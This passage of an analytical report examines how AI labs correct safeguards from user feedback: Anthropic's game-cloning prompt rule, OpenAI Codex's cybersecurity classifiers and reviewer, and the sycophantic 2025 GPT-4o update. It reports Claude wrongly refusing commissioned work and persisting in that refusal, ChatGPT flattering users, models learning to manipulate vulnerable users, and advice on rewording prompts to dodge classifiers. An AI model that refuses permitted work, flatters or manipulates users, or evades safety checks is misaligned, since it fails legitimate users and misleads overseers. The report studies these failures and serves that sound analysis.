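The text was also broader than Osmani's description of it. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to steer Claude away from "someone else's specific game", but the prohibition covered any specific existing game, with no exception for cases where the owner had given permission. Read literally, it ruled out a chess program. It also went further than US copyright law, which protects a game's art, text and code but generally not its rules. Someone who writes new code and draws new art for an old set of rules may be recreating a specific game without infringing anything.

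The phrase about games "called original" made it harder for honest users to correct a mistake. Anthropic had an obvious reason to include it, since anyone who copies a game can change the title. But a developer whose original game resembles a famous one will naturally tell Claude that the game is original, and the prompt told Claude not to rely on that.

### Issue 106167

The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC makes personalized digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. On October 30, the developer filed issue 106167 on the Claude Code tracker, reporting that Claude had begun refusing this work because of a server-side instruction. According to Constantin, the developer objected to "a blanket category rule" that could not distinguish piracy from professional work commissioned by a game's owner.

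The rule explicitly allowed most games, so "blanket" overstates it. But for a business that makes digital versions of specific existing games, it was close to a complete ban in practice.

One commenter wrote that the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered port unless it was for the rights holders. The disagreement depends on what "own the games" means, and the developer's description fits two kinds of client. A publisher that owns the rights to a wargame can commission a digital version, and refusing that work would be an over-refusal under Anthropic's policy. A collector who owns a boxed copy does not own the copyright in its map and rulebook, so refusing the collector may be correct.

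Claude usually cannot settle this from the code. The developer asked Anthropic to aim the rule at real infringement and to offer professionals a way to verify themselves. The request is reasonable, but this verification would be harder to run than the Cyber Verification Program, because a security tester's identity and job stay much the same across projects, while a wargame developer would need to show permission for each game.

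Anthropic's support bot told the developer that the policy covered all customers without exception. The developer's two support tickets later went to staff, and the developer also filed an appeal. An appeal was probably the wrong channel, since Anthropic's appeals page deals with action against accounts and this account was still working. Meanwhile, Osmani was inviting people on X to send him individual cases. Anthropic rewrote the rule soon afterward, so a customer who took the bot's answer as final would have given up too early.

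### How asking about the rule may have caused refusals

In an update to the issue, the developer said that Claude had kept doing the work after the rule reportedly arrived. Claude began refusing only after the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected their projects, and it then kept refusing in new sessions on the same code.

A commenter suggested that the refusal was now stored in the project's memory or its Git history (the record of past changes). This is plausible because Claude Code can save notes about a project and read them in later sessions, and the billing bug over "HERMES.md" showed that text in a project's recent history can affect how Anthropic handles a request. When answering the developer's question, Claude might have concluded that the wargames were forbidden recreations and recorded this in its notes or in the description of a change. Claude would then see that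 conclusion at the start of each new session and might follow it without reassessing the project.

The developer planned to try clearing the stored text. If the commenter was right, installing version 2.1.317 might not have fixed the problem for this project, because Anthropic can rewrite its own prompt but not the notes on a customer's computer.

There are other explanations. The rule could have reached this account several days after October 27, at about the time the developer asked about it, in which case the question had no effect. Companies often switch on server-side changes for some users before others, and the developer, who gave the same approximate date as Chasm, may have taken it from the X post. Claude's answers also vary between runs, and some of the later tasks may have looked more like copying.

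Two experiments would help distinguish these possibilities. The developer could repeat a refused request several times on a fresh copy of the code, without the notes or Git history. If Claude consistently did the work there and refused in the original project, the stored text would be the likely cause. The developer could also try the original project with a model other than Opus 5.5, since Osmani mentioned the rule only for that model. If a model without the rule cited it anyway, the citation must have come from text in the project.

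An engineer at Anthropic who reran only the refused message, without the project's notes, might get a working game and see no fault to fix.

Other developers may have had the same experience. A widely read post about a hidden rule would prompt many people to ask Claude whether the rule applied to them. If asking could start a lasting refusal, the publicity increased both wrong refusals and complaints about them.

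### Which complaints led to the revision

The post on X almost certainly prompted the confirmation, because Osmani replied to it directly. Press coverage probably mattered less at that stage. Parreno's article appeared about six hours before the reply, but it mostly repeated what Chasm had posted.

News of the confirmation spread slowly. On November 1, two days after Osmani's reply, Constantin, who had read the GitHub issues, still wrote that Anthropic had not announced a change. Anthropic had probably not posted Osmani's explanation on those issues, so the people who filed them might have missed it too.

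It is harder to tell what prompted the revision. In the five days between Osmani's two posts, developers complained on the tracker and on X, and some presumably sent him their cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* drew on a wave of GitHub issues and brought the complaints to a wider audience. When Osmani announced the new rule, he acknowledged that "some of you" had run into the problem, but the published accounts of his post don't identify a particular report or channel.

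The revision helped people who had named an existing game as a reference, which was not the main complaint in issue 106167. The reported changes did not include the verification path that the wargame developer wanted. This is limited evidence, but the issue probably had little influence on the new wording. Other issues on the tracker may have had more.

The tracker could also have worked indirectly, through the press. Reporters needed both the text of the rule, which came from Chasm's post, and an example from issue 106167 of a working business with an arguable right to the projects Claude refused, to show that the rule was affecting people other than pirates. An issue can influence a company this way even if nobody there answers it. The revision came before the tracker's two-week inactivity timer could have marked any of these issues as stale, so this case doesn't show what effect the timer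 has.

Anthropic might have loosened the rule without any of this. Osmani had promised further adjustments in his first reply, and the company could look for refusals in its own records. Anthropic had withdrawn a different system prompt instruction in April because of its own tests, and only the company knows whether similar tests prompted the November change. Outsiders also can't count the relevant complaints accurately, because some game developers that month were reporting cybersecurity flags, which a new game rule would not remove.

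### What a copyright rule shows about safety rules

The game rule protects other companies' property, so loosening it is less dangerous than loosening a safety rule. If Anthropic goes too far, the result is more cloned games and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas loosening a filter on exploit code too far could lead to an attack on a hospital. Anthropic revised the game rule within eight days, but a lab might not relax a safety filter as quickly, even after equally good complaints.

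The case is better evidence of how such rules get corrected. Anthropic could rewrite two sentences without retraining anything, and users could compare the published text with what Claude had refused. Someone blocked by a classifier has no text to quote and can only describe the request. Secrecy had gained Anthropic little, since a user found the rule after about three days, though publishing a prompt rule does make it easier to evade.

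Copyright also differs from most safety rules in who has a reason to complain when the model is too permissive. A game studio can easily recognize a clone of its game on sale, even if it can't tell which model wrote the code. Anthropic could therefore hear from both studios whose games were copied and users who were wrongly refused, and use their reports to adjust the rule. In both of his invitations, however, Osmani asked only for reports of wrong refusals.

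## False cybersecurity flags in OpenAI's Codex

Once somebody had posted Anthropic's game rule, users could check Claude's refusals against it. Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can do the same with its automatic reviewer, an AI model that approves or denies risky commands. The reviewer's default instructions are open source, as is the program on the user's computer. The classifiers that look for signs of cyberattacks run on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders can't inspect them. Users complained about the reviewer and the classifiers in 2026. OpenAI withdrew faulty reviewer instructions after four days, but complaints about the classifiers continued for at least six months.

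### The safeguards of February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which roughly means the ability to automate serious attacks or to find and exploit important vulnerabilities by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was taking a precautionary approach, with its most extensive cybersecurity safeguards so far.

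OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides security work into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Who could get help |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Teaching material, everyday security work | Everyone |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploits, large-scale scanning | Logged-in users, but frequent users had to verify their identity |
| Harmful actions | Stealing credentials or running malware on other people's systems | Nobody |

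OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions, but the system card is inconsistent about dual-use requests. According to one passage, the model completes them, and according to another, it leaves out the high-risk details. A penetration tester who got a partial answer therefore couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake.

A two-stage monitor also checked prompts, commands and answers. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assigned it to a group. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples labeled by security experts.

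| Result on difficult examples | User prompts | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky examples that the monitor flagged (recall) | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 37.1% | 24.1% |

For the model's answers, that is about three wrong flags for every correct one. OpenAI acknowledged this drawback and wrote that it had put safety first by catching as many dangerous interactions as possible.

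The ratio in daily use could be better or worse, because ordinary coding is easier to classify than these examples but dangerous requests are much rarer. Suppose, with invented rates, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor catches 90% of those and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 11 wrong flags for every correct one. OpenAI noted that false positives also fill the queue for human review and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

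Before the launch, OpenAI had testers look for under-refusals, and in 2,151 hours they submitted 279 examples of risky content that the reasoning model had let through. Expert labelers confirmed 132 of them, or one for every 16 hours of testing. In a separate exercise of 1,375 hours, testers found six "universal" jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute found its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours, though it could take many tries to work. OpenAI kept the confirmed misses for testing later versions. The card describes no similar search for harmless work that the monitor blocked, so users mostly had to find those errors themselves.

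### What a flag could do to an account

A flag could reroute the conversation to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cybersecurity skills. The flag also counted toward a record of the account's behavior, and OpenAI could warn, restrict or ban an account with a bad record.

The remedy was Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched on the same day as the model. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing software or from someone planning to attack it, and warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted them. Members still could not use Codex for harmful actions.

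Like Anthropic's verification program, this one suits people who do security work and can prove who they are. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, one user complained about having to supply government ID and a selfie video, and wrote that "Paying $2400 a year is not enough". The thread's original poster had reported only that the web version was stuck on an older model. Another participant pointed out that the new model worked in the command-line program, so verification may have had nothing to do with the original problem.

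### The model name in the logs

At first, OpenAI did not notify most users when it rerouted their requests. Codex kept answering, but more slowly or less well, much as Claude Fable 5 did four months later under Anthropic's hidden safeguard. Slowness alone was weak evidence of rerouting, because servers are often overloaded after a launch. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an early user found the model about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that overloaded servers were the cause.

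A subscriber posted better evidence in *Ask HN* (2026), on Hacker News. He had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of February 12 when it suddenly became much slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging, and at 20:41 UTC the log recorded a completed answer from GPT-5.2.

That line contained the response's ID, the exact time and the name of the substituted model, so an engineer at OpenAI could have looked up the event. Few of the reports about Claude on Cursor's forum were as precise. But the log did not record why the model had changed. The subscriber linked to issue 11561 on the Codex tracker and suggested that a post on X by Alexander Embiricos, of OpenAI's Codex team, might explain it. The post's ID dates it to just after midnight UTC on February 11. If the subscriber was right, an explanation had been public for almost two days, but not where a Codex user would see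 it.

The best-known account of the cause is a secondhand one from connorshinn, a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter. He objected to the thread's title and wrote that a bug had made OpenAI flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake. He thought OpenAI had since fixed it and that most people needed to do nothing. He cited no source for the bug and did not present himself as an OpenAI employee.

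OpenAI's own explanation is more general. OpenAI says on the Cyber Safety page of its *Codex Manual* that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The page does not mention a bug or give a duration or the number of affected accounts. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but this was a forecast about traffic rather than users, and a few hundred developers could lose access to the model for a day without changing that figure much.

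If there was a bug, fixing it did not end the problem for the subscriber who posted the log. He later added that the rerouting had returned even though he had verified his identity, which was supposed to prevent it. This is one person's account, and he didn't post a second log line.

On the Cyber Safety page, OpenAI promised to show a notice whenever it rerouted a request, first in a test version of the command-line program and within days in all versions. It also said it planned to check individual requests in most cases instead of restricting whole accounts. The second change matters more for reports of false flags, because users with restricted accounts tend to report the wrong request, as the user with the delayed recipe question did.

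By the time of GPT-5.6 that summer, according to OpenAI, Codex told users when an extra safety check was delaying an answer and let them retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI said this control would not switch models without telling the user. Account-level checks remained, however, and new requests that looked risky could prolong them.

### Version 0.144.0

The July fault involved the automatic reviewer, which Codex's code calls Guardian. Codex normally works inside a restricted part of the user's computer, without network access. To go beyond those limits, it needs approval from the user or, if the user has chosen that option, from Guardian. Guardian checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive commands. If Guardian crashes or takes too long, the command does not run. OpenAI listed the user as the default reviewer, in which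 case a fault in Guardian would affect only people who had switched it on.

Version 0.144.0 left testing on July 9, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex, reports that this version gave the reviewer new instructions, which led it to treat ordinary uploads to a developer's own private repository as data theft. According to the post, the reviewer also blocked developers from publishing software packages and replacing old passwords. On July 13, OpenAI released version 0.144.2, which restored the previous instructions, request format and tool behavior.

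The post quotes OpenAI's release note for 0.144.2, which attributes the change to "a prompting regression", meaning that new instructions had made the reviewer worse. This supports the main point, that OpenAI shipped a bad prompt and withdrew it within four days. The note doesn't mention uploads, for which the post cites the release notes for 0.144.0. OpenAI is unlikely to have listed faults there that it had not yet discovered. The post cites no source for the packages and passwords.

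The story about uploads is still plausible. Uploading code sends a company's files to another computer, which the reviewer is supposed to watch for. Whether the upload is theft depends on who owns the destination, so a small change in the instructions about ownership could easily make a routine command look suspicious. But the post names no user whose upload the reviewer blocked, and it makes other mistakes. It treats the reviewer and the cybersecurity classifiers as one system, and it claims that Trusted Access covers only individuals, although OpenAI had offered it to whole teams since February.

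### The complaints that continued

Complaints about the classifiers arrived more slowly. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, on the same blog, describes three from April. In issue 19533, a developer was reorganizing a user interface in their own code. In issue 19594, the flag interrupted work on an entry for a machine-learning competition. In issue 19245, someone was improving a video downloader that used cookies from their own browser. Cookies can give access to an account, so the downloader might have warranted scrutiny, but the other two tasks had no obvious connection with attacks.

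OpenAI staff answered at least one of these reports: "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier." The people who filed the session-name reports got less than that from Anthropic in two months. In that reply, OpenAI staff didn't tell the developer whether they agreed that the flag was wrong, what had caused it, or when it would stop.

New issues appeared through the summer. In July, a network defender called the Codex app "operationally unusable" with GPT-5.6's classifiers, and on July 11 another user reported that the system kept hiding answers about authorized defensive work. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* lists further issues up to August and reports that a flag could persist across unrelated sessions, even after the user logged out and back in, as one would expect from an account-level restriction. In issue 22988, the flagged user also couldn't complete the Trusted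 Access verification that was supposed to help.

Vaughan's posts together cite 11 such issues from April to July 11, a period in which the tracker assigned about 13,200 numbers to issues and pull requests. Someone reading every entry would have met one of these reports about once in every 1,200 entries, with no sudden increase to attract attention. The posts are not a complete count, and the number of complaints is a poor measure of error rates.

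The blog's advice would make the errors even harder to see. It suggests replacing "token exfiltration vulnerability" with "credential-leak issue" and describing the project as defensive in a file that Codex reads. As with the booking site, rewording leaves OpenAI with no sign that the flag was wrong. Attackers can also describe their projects as defensive, so OpenAI can't train the classifier to rely on such descriptions. The posts do recommend running /feedback after each false flag, and users lose nothing by doing so before they reword anything.

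### Why OpenAI fixed one fault in four days

An obvious explanation is that the July fault was specific to one version of the program. A developer could repeat the same upload on the old and new versions and see which failed. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the old reviewer denied 1% of ordinary uploads and the new one denied half. About a dozen tries on each version would usually reveal the difference. If a change to a classifier doubled its false flags from 0.1% to 0.2% of harmless requests, an engineer would need about 23,500 harmless requests from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

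OpenAI has plenty of requests but has trouble knowing which were harmless, and users could help by reporting mistaken flags. Users can't compare classifier versions themselves, because they can't reinstall last month's classifier. The models change too. In June, KenkoGeek (2026) asked on OpenAI's forum for the return of GPT-5.3-Codex, but by then subscribers could no longer select either model involved in the February rerouting.

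The version number can't be the whole explanation. If connorshinn was right, OpenAI fixed the February bug quickly even though it affected how accounts were flagged rather than a particular release. Claude Code's session-name bug was still there weeks after users had found the responsible code, so being able to isolate a fault isn't enough unless someone at the company decides to work on it.

It probably mattered more that OpenAI could undo the July change without giving up any protection it wanted. The company had used the reviewer's earlier instructions until July 9 and had accepted their risks, so it could restore them without a new judgment about which uploads were dangerous. Making the classifiers more lenient would let more attacks through, and OpenAI already knew from its testers that the monitor missed some. Even when a complaint about a false flag is convincing, an engineer still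 has to find a change that fixes it without creating new misses.

The reviewer also gives developers better evidence for a report than an account restriction does. The Codex app shows a denial next to the command, sometimes with a risk level and an assessment of whether the user had authorized it. A developer can copy this into an issue and point out that the destination was their own repository. Someone whose account OpenAI has restricted may not know which conversation to copy.

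Pressure from users is a weaker explanation for the speed. Users blocked by the reviewer could approve commands themselves or return to an earlier version. People with restricted accounts had fewer workarounds, and their complaints lasted longer.

### How the Codex tracker handles such reports

OpenAI also uses AI to sort its issues. Codex version 0.170.0, released on November 18, 2026, included two fixes to a tool that suggests labels for new issues, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints OpenAI's notes. The repository also contains instructions for an AI agent that summarizes recent issues by part of the program, such as the terminal interface or the desktop app. According to SkillsMP, a catalog of such instructions, the summaries are useful for labels that belong to a particular owner.

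This arrangement works well for faults in the program, including those in the reviewer. But a false cybersecurity flag can appear in the terminal, the app or an editor without any of them having caused it. Without their own label, the summaries could split reports of these flags among several teams, none of which can change the classifier. A single label would also show whether many reports arrived on the same day, which would suggest a sudden change like the one suspected in February.

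The public record of fixes is similarly uneven. Each entry in the release notes has a number and the name of the engineer responsible, and version 0.170.0 contained three changes to Guardian. A user whose upload failed in July could find out that OpenAI had withdrawn the prompt and then test the new version. The release notes cover the program, so a user with a false cybersecurity flag would not find a classifier update there. The issue might be closed with a reply, and the user could only check whether anything had changed by trying the same work again and risking another flag on the account.

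OpenAI asks people to report false flags through /feedback, not the tracker. Users also recommend the command. One called it the fastest way to reach Codex's developers in *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded*, a forum thread about missing models. OpenAI's Cyber Safety page does not list what the command sends. Version 0.169.0, released on November 13, lets users save a report's diagnostic files locally even where their settings forbid uploads, which implies that reports normally upload them. A company with confidential code can now inspect the files before deciding whether to share them.

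### Codex in November 2026

Version 0.166.0, from October 29, also added clearer explanations after a block and lets the user select a safer follow-up request. This is better for users than guessing which word caused the block, but it also makes it easier to move on without reporting a mistake. OpenAI could learn something from those selections, though they don't show whether the user was wrongly blocked or had asked for something forbidden. A button for "my original request was allowed" beside the suggestions would separate the two cases, at least when users are honest.

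Trusted Access now has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks on systems to test them. Approval for Blue does not include Red, and it applies only to a particular person or service using a particular model and product. Someone approved for Codex may therefore still be blocked elsewhere.

In its guidance for API customers, OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the more serious rating. It says it is still adjusting the safeguards and warns that they may flag legitimate defensive work. Customers who believe they have wrongly lost access can ask support to restore it before a seven-day restriction ends. The guidance does not mention GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in mid-November, and gives no false-positive rate for any model. A Codex user who switches to GPT-6.2 and sees fewer flags can't tell whether the classifier has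 improved or an earlier restriction on the account has expired.

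## User ratings and the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025

Few people reported false flags in Codex, but many of those who did described what had gone wrong. OpenAI gets far more feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, though it is much less detailed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update trained partly on those ratings, then withdrew it within days because ChatGPT had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily.

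Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it, so it is an error by the company's own standard. Sycophancy often leaves the user satisfied, as an under-refusal does, though it isn't strictly one because the user may not have asked for anything forbidden.

### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

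OpenAI wrote that the faulty model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, on May 2, described the training and the checks in much more detail.

### How a thumbs-up became a training signal

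During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Users haven't seen these new answers, so a lab would typically train a reward model on past ratings to predict how users would rate them.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

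An invented example shows how that can happen. A user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Training favors the flattering answer once w exceeds one third. At w = 0.2, it still favors the honest answer, by 0.74 to 0.66, so an engineer who tested this change alone would have seen no problem. The same would be true of a second change that favors agreeable answers about as strongly. But the two together would be like raising w to 0.4, and training would then favor the flattering answer by 0.72 to 0.68.

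OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals used in training. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reported that teams that examined the update found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### Why users may reward agreement

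People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. A user who is told their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up immediately and lose money on the plan a year later.

Researchers had also warned that people tend to prefer agreeable answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Later evidence suggests that the preference is weaker and less uniform than that finding implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

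| Who compared the answers | Overall gap | Gap when the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Members of the public (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators from five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so a liking for flattery doesn't fully explain it. But Chatbot Arena voters clearly preferred agreement even when a user was wrong about a moral question or another person. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's rating buttons, because its voters choose what to ask. None of the three consists of thumbs-up clicks on single answers, so they are only a rough guide to what OpenAI trained on.

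Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When they placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

### How an average rating can hide a rare harm

In a hypothetical example, users rate 100,000 conversations with an old model and 100,000 with a new one. In each group, 100 conversations are with people who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The new model is more pleasant in everyday conversations but worse at urging these people to talk to a doctor.

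| Thumbs-up ratings | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 99,900 everyday conversations | 79,920 | 81,918 |
| 100 conversations about stopping medicine | 70 | 30 |
| Share of all conversations | 80.0% | 81.9% |

Approval in the serious conversations falls by more than half, but this lowers the overall average by only 0.04 percentage points, so the lab would still see a clear improvement.

Sorting user ratings by subject can reveal bad advice if the users who receive it dislike it. But people who want to stop taking their medicine may be pleased when the model calls the decision brave. If 90 out of 100 of them click thumbs-up, even the sorted ratings can show an improvement, and the lab has to read the conversations to find out that the advice got worse.

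Five months before the update, Williams and Carroll (2024) had shown a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. OpenAI has not reported anything like this in GPT-4o, but the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce a harm that barely shows up in averages across users.

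An overall rate can hide much higher rates of sycophancy on particular topics, even when the measurement doesn't depend on users' approval. An Anthropic study that Willison quoted in May 2026 used an automatic classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### What the checks showed before release

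OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | The update was among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
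| Expert testers | Long hands-on conversations | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that the updated model validated users too readily. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers had heard specific concerns about sycophancy as well as vague ones about the update.

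OpenAI said it launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and it described the testers' objections as subjective. A few people's impressions can look weak beside measurements from a much larger group. Commercial goals probably mattered too. By April 2025, the product team considered the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT an important measure, and the update raised that rate.

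Users could like the new version because it flattered them, so the trial results did not contradict the testers. The trial measured whether people enjoyed the answers and came back, while the testers judged whether the answers followed the Model Spec. Adding users to the trial would have made its measurements more precise, but would not have shown whether the answers followed the Model Spec.

### What the public complaints did

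Complaints began as soon as the update reached everyone. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. This example takes seconds to understand, and other users could try similar questions. Developers wrongly flagged for cybersecurity reasons rarely have such convincing evidence.

OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, and in its second account of the update it listed user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend. It did not say how much weight it gave public posts or whether the ratings had turned negative. The posts probably mattered a great deal, because the trial's ratings had supported the launch only days earlier.

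The complaints were less useful for deciding what to restore. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too, though its sycophancy was milder and harder to show in a single screenshot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too "sycophant-y". OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

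### What OpenAI has changed since

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when trial results look good.
- Add sycophancy tests to the release process and give expert testers more weight.
- Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.
- Let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly.
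- Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI published sycophancy test results with GPT-5 in August 2025. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. A more persuasive check, of randomly chosen answers from real use, found 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying users.

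That October, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Even rare problems can affect many ChatGPT users. OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated that this would be about 560,000 people.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need user ratings. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automatic graders then count bad behavior in the new answers. This method could have tested the 2025 update on millions of realistic conversations before release, but it could have detected the flattery only if a grader checked for it.

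*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the published study of GPT-5.4 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers 20 behaviors that OpenAI tracked, but sycophancy is not one of them. The closest is emotional reliance on the chatbot. They predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 answers, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but measured 32.1 after release. The method did better overall, correctly predicting the direction of large changes in 84% of cases, though it cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

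By September 2026, OpenAI was also testing for the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused fewer of these than its predecessors while handling harmful requests more safely. The card's tests for users under 18 cover emotional reliance.

OpenAI has published less about changes to its feedback channels. Users can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, as OpenAI promised. According to the GPT-5 card, the company still uses preferences in at least one place, to help train the router that decides which model answers a question. OpenAI also still faces pressure to please users. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

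### Ratings, comments and public issues compared

| | Rating | Written comment | Public issue or post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | Approval or disapproval of an answer | A description of the problem | A description, plus any evidence the user is willing to publish |
| What the lab can learn | Whether a change made answers more or less popular | What the user wanted and what seemed wrong | The same, and whether other people can reproduce it |
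| What remains unclear | The reason | How many others have the problem | How typical the people who post are |

Ratings are best for detecting small changes that affect many responses. With a million ratings for each of two versions, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in approval would be too large to attribute to chance, though no single user could notice it. But a thumbs-down does not show whether the answer was wrong, too long, too flattering or a refusal.

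Written comments can be informative even when the user is delighted. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no one else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and OpenAI's strategy chief later said the emails had put the new behavior "on our radar". If these people had only clicked thumbs-up, OpenAI would have recorded them as satisfied, and training on those clicks would have encouraged more such conversations.

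*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also found comments in which users blamed the flattery on training on human preferences, a business decision to keep people engaged, or users themselves. The first theory is close to OpenAI's own explanation, which some of these users may have already read. Other users had stopped chatting with AI and used it only for practical tasks. They no longer rate the kind of conversation that drove them away, so the remaining ratings come increasingly from people who don't mind the flattery.

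Ratings do reach more people than any issue tracker can, because most ChatGPT users will never open a GitHub account to describe a bad answer but can press a button. A lab that ignored ratings would be left with the views of its most vocal customers, which can change quickly. Four months after users mocked GPT-4o for flattery, others complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. A lab that followed only public complaints might have made its model less flattering in April and then reversed the change in August.

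This reach helps more with some errors than others. In the expected-reports formula, a button raises the chance that a user reports a mistake, but only if the user recognizes it as one. A user whose harmless request was refused will probably click thumbs-down, which is the right signal, but someone who was refused ransomware may click it too, and someone who receives unearned praise may click thumbs-up. If a lab trains directly on all these clicks, it teaches the model to refuse less and agree more, whether or not the policy calls for it. A thumbs-down on a visible fallback in Fable 5 is easier to interpret, because the lab at least knows which event the user probably disliked.

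A safer use of ratings is to help reviewers choose which conversations to read, with users' permission. Reviewers would need some conversations rated thumbs-down, some unrated, and plenty rated thumbs-up, since flattering answers are most likely to be in the thumbs-up group.

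## What bug bounties pay for and what they exclude

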